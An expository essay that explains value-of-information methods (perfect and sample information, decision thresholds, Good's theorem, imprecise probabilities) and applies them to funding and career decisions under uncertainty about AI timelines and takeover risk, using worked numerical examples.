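# Value-of-information analysis for AI timeline and risk forecasts

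## How the worth of a forecast is calculated

Value-of-information analysis is a part of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It calculates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it first learned something. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gave the method its standard definitions, which were meant for business problems such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. Health economists have since used it to judge which medical studies to fund.

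The same analysis applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, funders and officials disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, and how hard it will be to make safe. A forecast on any of these questions can change many people's beliefs without changing what any of them should do. Someone with a budget to spend or a law to draft can use the analysis to identify which uncertainties, if reduced, would change their best action.

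### The parts of a decision

A decision here means a choice from a list of actions whose results depend on something the decision-maker does not know. Each way the unknown could turn out is a state, and each pair of an action and a state has a payoff, a number for how good the result would be. The prior is the decision-maker's set of probabilities for the states before learning anything new. A signal is anything the decision-maker might observe before choosing, such as a survey, a laboratory test or an expert's forecast. The posterior is the revised set of probabilities after the signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state s after signal x is P(s) × P(x | s) / P(x), where P(x | s) is the chance of seeing x if s is the true state.

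Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that the decision-maker first picks out the "reasonable contenders" by intuition, then uses formal analysis only to choose among them. This kind of calculation therefore omits any value a forecast has in prompting someone to think of a new plan.

AI timelines are a probability distribution over when AI with a stated capability will arrive. The capability has to be stated because people use terms like "human-level AI" for quite different thresholds. In *Broad Timelines*, published by the AI research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. To calculate with such a distribution, an analyst has to divide it into a few states. Ord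 does this for a 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and gets 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty can serve as states, like an arrival date. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves once it can do most AI research itself. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend.

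The calculation needs payoffs as well as probabilities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) observes that different strategies make sense under short and long timelines. It recommends considering both the probability of each scenario and the impact a strategy would have if that scenario came true. This impact, which the note calls leverage, is the value entered in each cell of a payoff table.

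### A funder with two programmes

A hypothetical funder must spend its whole budget on one of two programmes. The fast programme funds work that produces results within a couple of years, such as tests and safeguards for existing AI models. The slow programme trains students and builds a new research field, which brings good results, but only after some years. The funder assigns a 40% probability to short timelines and 60% to long ones.

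| | Short timelines (40%) | Long timelines (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Slow programme | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

The expected payoff of the fast programme is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and that of the slow one is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2. The fast programme is slightly better, even though the funder thinks long timelines are more likely. Payoffs can also be measured in units other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest patients cured or hours of research, so long as each extra unit is worth about as much as the last.

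Suppose the funder could learn the truth before choosing. If timelines were short, the funder would pick the fast programme and get 10; if long, the slow programme and 9. Before the answer arrives, that prospect is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. The improvement over 6.4 is 3.0, and this is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. In general, writing u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s,

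EVPI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

The symbol Σₛ means "add up over the states" and maxₐ means "take the best action". The order of these operations depends on whether the funder knows the state before choosing a programme. If so, we take the best programme for each state and then average the results. Otherwise, we average each programme's results across the states first, then choose the one programme with the best average to use in every state.

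Weighting the gain from each possible answer by its probability gives the same number. Learning that timelines are short would gain this funder nothing, because the funder was going to choose the fast programme anyway. Learning that they are long would lead the funder to switch programmes, raising the payoff from 4 to 9. This answer has a probability of 60%, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0, all of it from the answer that changes the funder's choice.

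EVPI is the most that any forecast of timelines can be worth to this funder, which is 3.0, however skilled the forecaster. This limit depends on the model used to calculate it. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, a paper on health models, cautions that EVPI covers only the uncertainty an analyst has written down, which may be incomplete. If the funder's table left out a third way that AI development could go, news about it might be worth more than 3.0.

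Real forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one answers "short" in 80% of the cases where timelines are short and in 30% of the cases where they are long. The funder would hear "short" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, and "long" with probability 0.50. By Bayes' rule, the probability of short timelines would then be 0.32 / 0.50 = 64% after hearing "short" and 0.08 / 0.50 = 16% after hearing "long".

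At 64% the fast programme has an expected payoff of 7.84 and the slow one 4.52, so the funder stays with the fast programme. At 16% the figures are 4.96 and 7.88, and the funder switches. Each answer is equally likely, so the expected payoff of listening first is (7.84 + 7.88) / 2 = 7.86. Subtracting 6.4 leaves 1.46. This is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI, and for a signal x the general formula is

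EVSI = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

An adviser who is wrong in a fifth of cases where timelines are short and nearly a third of cases where they are long still provides about half the value of a perfect forecast.

Subtracting the forecast's price from this value gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. If the forecast costs 1 unit, the funder is 0.46 better off. At a price of 2 it is not worth buying, even though perfect knowledge would be worth 3. In medicine, analysts multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect, then compare the total with the cost of a study (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*). A published AI forecast can likewise serve many funders at once, so it may be worth its price to them collectively even if it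 is too expensive for one alone.

A second funder faces the same two programmes but starts 80% confident of short timelines. A forecast of "short" from the same forecaster would raise this funder's probability of short timelines to 91%, and a forecast of "long" would lower it to 53%. Both changes are large, but the fast programme remains the better choice either way, because the slow one is better only when that probability is below about 38%. The forecast therefore has an EVSI of exactly zero. Perfect information would still be worth 1.0, because certainty that timelines are long would reverse the choice.

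How far an answer should move a belief, whether or not any action changes, is a different quantity, better called "informativeness". Some studies call both quantities "value of information", and this usage has a respectable basis. Jackson and colleagues show that when a model serves only to estimate something, with no policy choice attached, the same formulas can be applied with the estimate itself as the "decision", and the benefit of research is then a reduction in variance. For the 80% funder, this calculation would show a gain in accuracy, even though the money would go to the same place.

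### More than one unknown

The funder so far has had a single thing to find out. Usually there are several, and the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the value of learning one of them for certain while the rest stay uncertain. If t is the quantity in question,

EVPPI(t) = Σₜ P(t) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | t) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s),

where a state s now fixes every unknown, t included. Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, note that EVPPI caps the EVSI of any study that bears on t alone. A survey about timelines cannot be worth more than knowing timelines.

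The example can be extended to include alignment difficulty. Alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, whatever the timelines. The fast programme is worth 3 more than in the table if alignment is easy and 3 less if it is hard, while the slow programme is worth the same either way. The averages are therefore unchanged, at 6.4 for the fast programme and 6.2 for the slow one. A funder who learned only that alignment is easy would expect 9.4 from the fast programme and keep it. One who learned only that it is hard would expect 3.4 from the fast programme and switch to the slow one for 6.2. The average of 9.4 and 6.2 is 7.8, so the EVPPI of alignment difficulty is 7.8 − 6.4 = 1.4. The EVPPI of timelines is still 3.0.

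Learning both is worth 3.0, less than the sum of their separate values (4.4), because alignment difficulty doesn't affect the choice once the funder knows the timelines. If timelines are short, the fast programme is better whether alignment is easy or hard (13 or 7, against 2), and if they are long, the slow one is better in both cases (9, against 7 or 1). Alignment difficulty is therefore worth learning only for someone who cannot find out about timelines. Any ranking of AI uncertainties by importance depends on what else the decision-maker will know when choosing.

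*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* gives three conditions under which an EVPPI is likely to be large: the quantity is very uncertain, it strongly affects the difference in payoff between the options, and the decision itself is in doubt. A forecast with a spread of a century, like Ord's, meets only the first condition.

Nobody can do these sums by hand for models of realistic size. Heath and colleagues describe the traditional computer method, which simulates a possible dataset, revises all the probabilities in light of it, runs the model many times to find the new best option, and repeats the process for the next dataset. The usual settings require thousands of runs for each of thousands of datasets. In their three health examples this took weeks, whereas four newer approximations took minutes or hours and gave similar answers. Computing power is therefore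 unlikely to limit the method's use for AI. The 80% and the 30%, the rates at which a forecaster is right and wrong, are harder to obtain. A weather forecaster can supply such rates from thousands of past days, but transformative AI will arrive only once, so a funder can only guess at the rates.

### Why free information never hurts a lone decision-maker

Before subtracting its cost, the forecast made neither funder worse off, and this holds generally. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Good proved that a coherent decision-maker never expects to lose by making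 a free observation before choosing.

The proof takes a few lines. For each action a and signal x, let

f(a, x) = Σₛ P(s) P(x | s) u(a, s),

which is the part of a's expected payoff that comes from cases where x turns up. Someone who waits for the signal can pick a separate action for each x and expects Σₓ maxₐ f(a, x). Someone who chooses now must pick one action for all of them and expects maxₐ Σₓ f(a, x). Call the best action now a\*. For every signal x, the best action after x does at least as well as a\*, so maxₐ f(a, x) ≥ f(a\*, x). Adding these inequalities up over all the signals gives the theorem. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best after every signal that could occur, as with the 80% funder. In ordinary words, the person who waits can always ignore what comes in and do a\* anyway.

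Frank Ramsey had reached the same result by a different argument in the 1920s but left it unpublished. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, plots the expected payoff of the best action against the probability of an unknown proposition and shows that the curve bends upwards. The possible posteriors average out to the prior, so on this curve the average payoff after seeing the evidence is higher than the payoff at the prior. The difference is the value of the evidence. Ramsey assumed that actions can vary smoothly, which makes the difference positive whenever the evidence is relevant. With only two programmes to choose from, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at about 38%, and evidence has no value if every possible posterior falls on the same line as the prior.

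Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out several of the conditions the theorem depends on. The decision-maker must hold a definite probability for each state, because one who holds a range of probabilities instead may not want free information. The decision-maker must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action given the new probabilities. Skyrms's example of someone who doesn't expect to update this way is a prisoner who firmly believes that a captor is about to implant a worm that will make the prisoner conclude the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. A funder who expects to panic at a forecast of short timelines has a milder form of the same problem.

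The observation must have no drawbacks, including delay. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to clear up before the events happen, when it will be too late for most responses. Waiting for it to clear up could be very harmful.

Good's theorem requires that gathering information not change the thing being observed. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry, so it can't be used when it is needed. The condition also fails when other people react to what the decision-maker learns, so the theorem covers only a lone decision-maker. For example, if a rival company speeds up on hearing that a government has commissioned a forecast, the payoffs change, and the step in the proof that falls back on a\* fails. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified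 conclusion "clearly false". That criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the theorem with its conditions attached.

The argument also assumes that a person values an action by what it brings about. In evidential decision theory, a rival account, a person values an action partly for what it indicates about the world, and Skyrms shows that the theorem then fails. For example, a psychologist might put a million dollars in a closed box only if a fairly reliable test predicts that a person will take that box and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would turn down a free peek into the box, because after looking they would take the money in both places whatever the box held, and being someone who does that is a sign that the box is empty.

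The proof treats a signal as a clear-cut item, such as the word "short", but the theorem also covers less definite kinds of learning. Someone who reads a long argument about AI progress, or just thinks harder about it, can change their probabilities without learning any single proposition. Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, shows that the theorem still holds if the decision-maker regards the coming change of mind as genuine learning, so that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities expected tomorrow.

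### Comparing two forecasters

The theorem shows that a free forecast is worth having, but it does not rank one forecast against another. The more accurate forecaster is better for everybody only in special cases, which the mathematician David Blackwell identified. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses "experiment" for any source of signals and adopts a demanding definition from earlier authors. Under that definition, one experiment is more informative than another if its user can do at least as well in every possible decision problem.

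Blackwell connects this to a property that does not involve decisions. Suppose that someone who sees only the result of experiment A can use random numbers to generate results with the same probabilities as those of experiment B in every state of the world. B is then A with noise added, and A is at least as good as B for every decision, because anyone who has A's result can simulate B's and act on that. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B must be A with noise added. Blackwell's 1951 paper proves the converse for two states. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

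Suppose an assistant passes on the answer from the funder's forecaster but reverses it one time in four. The message is a noisy copy of the answer, and no client could prefer it to the original, whatever decision they face. For the 40% funder, the forecast's value falls from 1.46 to 0.68.

A more cautious forecaster answers "short" in half of the short cases and 5% of the long ones. Neither this forecaster nor the original is a noisy copy of the other. The funder with the 40% prior does better with the original, because the cautious forecaster's EVSI is only 1.25. But suppose an official with the same prior is considering a drastic measure that makes sense only if short timelines are more than 80% likely. The original forecaster can raise the official's probability to 64% at most, so that forecast has no value for this decision. A "short" from the cautious forecaster raises it to 87%, which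 is enough to justify the measure. Most pairs of forecasters are probably like this one, and no single accuracy score can rank such a pair for every client.

### Origins

Good's note had several forerunners besides Ramsey's manuscript. In a preamble to the published version of that manuscript, Nils-Eric Sahlin cites C. S. Peirce's 1876 essay on the economy of research as an early discussion of the problem. Torsell argues for including Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who visited Cambridge in 1929–30. In 1931 she published an argument that, over a series of bets, a bettor with more evidence can expect to gain at least as much as one with less. L. J. Savage included a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

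While these authors mostly wanted to know why evidence is worth having, Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to know how much of it to gather. They used the term "preposterior analysis" for working out, before a study, what one would do after each possible result. The EVSI calculation above is an example. They made the analysis practical by assuming that the cost of a study can be subtracted from the payoff of the final decision, which lets an analyst compare studies of different sizes and choose the one with the greatest net gain. They claimed little originality, and thought it "better than even money" that any particular formula in the book had already appeared in print.

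Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) brought the idea into engineering and calculated a separate value for each unknown. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, the company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost in advance would add only 1/96, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. Managers might well find it more natural to study their own costs, even though doing so would barely increase the expected profit. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, whereas for the funder with two programmes the joint value was well below the sum.

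## Threshold and break-even calculations

The funder with two programmes should switch from the fast one to the slow one when the probability of short timelines falls below about 38%. This is a decision threshold, the probability at which two actions have equal expected value. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives such thresholds for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. A forecast has value only if it could move the decision-maker's probability across a threshold, so finding the threshold is often the quickest way to tell whether the forecast matters.

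### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define the benefit B as how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm H as how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. The two choices are therefore equally good when pB = (1 − p)H, which gives

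p\* = H / (H + B).

The general rule is to act when the probability that action is needed exceeds H / (H + B), where H is the loss from acting when there is no need and B is the net benefit of acting when there is. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, a doctor should give it whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. If an action costs C in either case and brings a gross benefit G only when it is needed, then H = C and B = G − C, so the threshold is C / G.

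For the funder, the fast programme is better by 10 − 2 = 8 if timelines are short and worse by 9 − 4 = 5 if they are long. The threshold probability of short timelines is therefore 5 / 13, or 38.5%. The funder's estimate of 40% is just above it, which is why a fallible forecast was worth so much.

A doctor who can order an imperfect test can withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability of disease that determine which to choose. The test is useful only between them, because below the lower threshold even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result would not justify withholding it.

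The same kind of bounds apply to the forecaster who answers "short" in 80% of short cases and 30% of long ones. Hearing "short" multiplies the odds of short timelines by 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67, and hearing "long" multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. Since the 38.5% threshold is equivalent to odds of 0.625, "short" can raise a funder's probability above it only from a starting point above 19.0%, and "long" can lower it below the threshold only from a starting point under 68.6%. The funder who began at 80% was outside the range between these two bounds. If the forecast costs 1 unit, it is worth buying only for starting probabilities between 31.6% and 49.0%. Above a price of about 1.54, no funder with these two programmes should buy it.

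The formula assumes that the probability and the payoffs are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the analyst then counts the event twice. A funder who defined the state as "AI causes a catastrophe" would have a similar problem, since a good safety programme changes the probability of that state. Arrival dates are a safer choice of state, provided the programmes do little to change them.

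### Adding a robust programme

Suppose the funder finds a third programme that yields 8 if timelines are short and 7.5 if they are long. This programme is a robust action, close to the best in both states but the best in neither. Forethought describes something similar, observing that people doing research aimed at short timelines also build a community that could work on other problems if timelines turn out longer.

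If p is the probability of short timelines, the expected payoffs are 4 + 6p for the fast programme, 9 − 7p for the slow one and 7.5 + 0.5p for the robust one. The robust programme beats the slow one when p is above 20% and the fast one when p is below 63.6%. The old threshold of 38.5% no longer matters, because the funder would choose neither of the original programmes at that probability.

At 40% the robust programme has an expected payoff of 7.7, compared with 6.4 for the fast one. The forecaster can still move the funder's probability to 64% or 16%, both outside the range where the robust programme is best. But after "short" the fast programme beats the robust one by only 0.02, and after "long" the slow programme beats it by 0.30. The forecast is therefore worth the average of these gains, 0.16, down almost nine tenths from 1.46. A perfect forecast would be worth 1.7, down from 3.0. Finding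 the third programme gains the funder 1.3 without any forecast, which is nearly as much as the forecast was worth before.

The effect is the opposite for the funder who starts at 80%. A forecast of "long" lowers that funder's probability to 53%, where the fast programme used to be the better choice. Now the robust programme is better, with an expected payoff of 7.77 against 7.20 for the fast one. The funder hears "long" 30% of the time, so the forecast's value rises from zero to 0.17. A robust option makes forecasts less useful to people near the old threshold, but it can make them more useful to people who were too confident for a forecast to move them across it.

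The compromise also needs a high enough payoff to be worth choosing. At every probability, either the fast or the slow programme has an expected payoff of at least 6.31, so the funder would never choose a third programme with a payoff of 6 in both states. Saying that most AI safety work is worth doing on any timeline amounts to claiming that good compromises are common, and whether they are depends on the payoffs.

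### A master's degree under four weightings

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin compares starting work in AI policy in January 2027 with first spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. Levin assumes the degree makes a person 40% more effective in each later year through 2036, after which it has no effect.

Levin first supposes that transformative AI arrives on a single median date, the end of 2033. Starting at once gives seven years of work. Doing the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the output, which is also equivalent to seven years of work, so the two options tie.

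Levin then replaces the median with a distribution over arrival dates, and the degree "barely wins" because the gains and losses vary unevenly with the date. The student loses the equivalent of 2 years of work without the degree if AI arrives at the end of 2028, breaks even if it arrives at the end of 2033, and gains 1.2 years if it arrives after 2036. A distribution centred on the break-even date can therefore favour either choice. For example, if half of the probability falls after 2036 and the rest is split between the end of 2028 and the end of 2033, the degree wins when the 2028 date has less than 30% probability and loses when it has more.

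Levin next asks when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since some will come before transformative AI and others after it. Levin weights four periods at 15%, 25%, 20% and 40%, using figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and then multiplies each weight by an estimate of leverage.

| Period | Output without degree | Output with degree | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Final share |
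|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 1 | 1.4 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 1 | 1.4 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

With the importance weights alone, the student loses 15 by taking the degree and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18. The total is 103 with the degree and 100 without it, a larger advantage for the degree than before. With leverage included, the loss triples to 45 while the gain stays at 18, and the total is 76 with the degree and 103 without it.

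The reversal comes entirely from the multiplier of 3. The multiplier of 1/3 doesn't affect the choice, because the student's output after 2036 is the same on both paths. If work before 2029 has just 1.2 times the leverage of later work, the degree's advantage disappears. At Levin's figure of 3, the degree would break even only if it doubled the student's output, or if the importance of the years before 2029 fell from 15% to 6% with the middle periods unchanged.

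Levin argues that work has extra leverage if timelines are short, because fewer people will have begun working on the problem and we already know roughly which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved. The figures are adapted from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Levin says they are quite possibly "totally wrong". Evidence about whether early leverage is nearer 1 or 3 could easily change this student's decision, while a revised median date probably would not.

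### How much more risk reduction short timelines require

Forethought's January 2026 note gives reasons to doubt a large multiplier. For work meant to prevent an AI takeover, it calculates leverage by multiplying the reduction in the probability of takeover by the value of the future if no takeover happens. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

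Two contributors estimated the second factor separately. One estimated that the future would be 1.29 times as valuable on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one, and the other estimated 1.54 times, which the note summarises as 30–50% more. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. This compares only leverage and doesn't account for how likely each timeline is.

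The threshold formula can account for that. Suppose each kind of work helps only on its own timeline, and consider just the 2027 and 2035 scenarios. If the achievable risk reduction is the same in both, work aimed at 2027 is better only when the 2027 scenario has more than 56% to 61% of their combined probability. If the achievable reduction is three times as large on the 2027 timeline, the threshold falls to between 30% and 34%. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately have a large enough advantage on short timelines to favor working on them. It doubts that funders do, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time.

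Each value estimate is the product of four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society then avoids serious mistakes in reflecting on those values or combining them. The contributors' estimates for 2027 are 0.21 and 0.044, which differ almost fivefold. Most of this difference cancels out because the break-even calculation uses only the ratio between each contributor's estimates for different timelines.

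The ratio depends mainly on the last two probabilities. If these were the same in 2027 and 2035, the medium timeline's advantage would shrink from roughly 30–50% to about 5%. The note describes several of the underlying numbers as "illegible guesses" and acknowledges that estimates made on another day could have put short timelines first. One contributor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the printed 0.14, so that contributor's ratio of 2035 to 2045 should be about 1.75 instead of 1.93.

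For work that would improve the future without affecting takeover risk, Forethought tentatively favours the longest timelines. Such work has value only if humanity avoids a takeover, and Forethought thinks this is more likely when there is more time to prepare.

### How effective safety spending has to be

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies a break-even calculation to a whole country. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones reasons that if the danger comes once in the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

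That last condition is demanding. Spending 5% of GDP for 20 years costs $85,000 per person. Valuing a life at $10 million, this breaks even only if it lowers the chance of death by 0.85 percentage points, which is 85% of the assumed risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.6% of GDP a year over the same 20 years.

Jones also builds a formal model with diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. It is zero only if effectiveness × years × willingness to pay is below 1, where willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which seems comfortably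 above that threshold.

Simple arithmetic gives a different answer. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in Jones's results it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of its cost. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over a ten-year period, which makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost. With both in years, the baseline figure falls from 3 to 0.3 (0.42 without an approximation that Jones uses), and the best amount to spend is zero.

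When the model is solved again with consistent units, the optimal budget at a 1% risk is above zero only if spending a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80% of the removable risk. With effectiveness at Jones's baseline, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the optimal budget is about 8% of GDP a year, but it falls to zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 28% of the removable risk. Jones's case for large spending therefore holds at the researchers' estimates if the money is reasonably effective, but not at the 1% used in the baseline.

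Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. These results have the same mismatch, so the true share of zeros should be higher. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Better evidence on what safety spending achieves could move the best budget between zero and a sum of that size, so that evidence may be worth more to a government than another survey about the size of the risk.

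Such evidence is scarce. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions Jones's assumption about how strongly risk responds to spending, and asks whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroid defence, where the technology is better understood. By Chevalier's rough figures, the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of a deadly strike by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones's model would use. At that value, removing the 1% AI risk would justify spending only about 0.4% of GDP a year over two decades.

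A rough estimate of the risk may be enough to evaluate a specific measure with known costs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade. They note that their estimates need not be accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". This threshold argument works best for measures such as protective equipment and prototype vaccines, whose price and effect officials can estimate. AI safety research has no comparable record of costs and effects from which to calculate the threshold.

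A threshold can also depend more on values than on evidence. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the highest probability of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the threshold is about 45% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. It drops to about 0.28% if the planner is moderately more averse to risk (a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1), because welfare then has a ceiling no matter how much consumption grows. A planner who starts with the researchers' 5% estimate should build the AI under the first assumption but not under the second, and raising the estimate to 10% would change neither choice.

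## When probabilities are imprecise

Decision thresholds are easiest to use with a single probability, but many people would struggle to explain why their probability of an AI catastrophe is 5% and not 3% or 12%. Some prefer an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities. The imprecision doesn't affect the decision if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of 38.5%, a funder whose probability of short timelines ranges from 60% to 90% should choose the fast programme over the slow one. But a range from 20% to 60% includes the threshold, so the funder needs a further rule for choosing. Under some of these rules, free information can make even a lone decision-maker worse off.

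### Reasons for holding a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has been tossed a hundred times and landed heads about half the time, while the other may be biased and has never been tossed. A person who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 1/2 for both, although much more evidence supports the first answer. A person who can give a range can say 1/2 for the tested coin and 0 to 1 for the other. The probability of an AI catastrophe is more like that of the untested coin, since there are no past cases to count.

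Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference lies in how much new evidence would change each probability. One more toss would barely change the probability for the tested coin but could change the other a good deal. This is true, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin.

A probability can also be imprecise when we know the exact probabilities of X and Y but not how the two are related. The chance that both are true lies somewhere between max{0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1} and min{P(X), P(Y)}. The original funder gave short timelines a 40% probability and hard alignment 50%, and assumed they were independent, which makes the probability of both 20%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

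Groups have a further reason to use imprecise probabilities. Suppose two advisers agree that timelines and alignment difficulty are unrelated, but one gives short timelines and hard alignment a probability of 1/3 each and the other gives them 2/3 each. Averaging the advisers' probabilities gives 1/2 for each claim and 5/18 for both together. If the claims were unrelated, the probability of both would be 1/4, so the average implies a connection that neither adviser believes in. An agency that keeps both sets of probabilities avoids this problem. Philosophers often describe an imprecise believer in a similar way, as a committee whose members each hold one exact view.

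### Three rules for choosing

Suppose the funder puts the probability of short timelines between 20% and 60%, and must choose among the fast programme, the slow one and a "flat" programme that yields 6 in either state.

| | Expected payoff at 20% | Expected payoff at 60% | Lowest in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 5.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Slow programme | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Flat programme | 6 | 6 | 6 |

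Maximin expected utility picks the action whose lowest expected payoff across the range of probabilities is highest. That action a maximises min E_p[u(a)], where the minimum is over every probability p in the range. Here it is the flat programme.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule in 1989 from conditions on a person's preferences. Expected utility theory requires that someone who prefers f to g also prefers a lottery between f and any third option h to the same lottery between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only where h has the same value in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. A person meets these two conditions and some standard ones, such as being able to rank all the options, exactly when they behave as if applying maximin to some set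 of probabilities.

The rule fits a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability can justify both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A maximin bettor who allows blue any probability from 0 to 2/3 makes both choices, because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 with red but 0 with blue, and 2/3 with "not red" but 1/3 with "not blue".

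E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any action that is best for at least one probability in the set. The funder may therefore choose the slow programme, which is best below 38.5%, or the fast one, which is best above it. The rule excludes the flat programme because it is never best, even though it is the maximin choice.

Maximality is more permissive. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines it as preferring A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. An option is allowed unless another option is preferred to it. All three programmes are allowed, because the fast one does worse than the flat one below 33% and the slow one does worse than the flat one above 43%.

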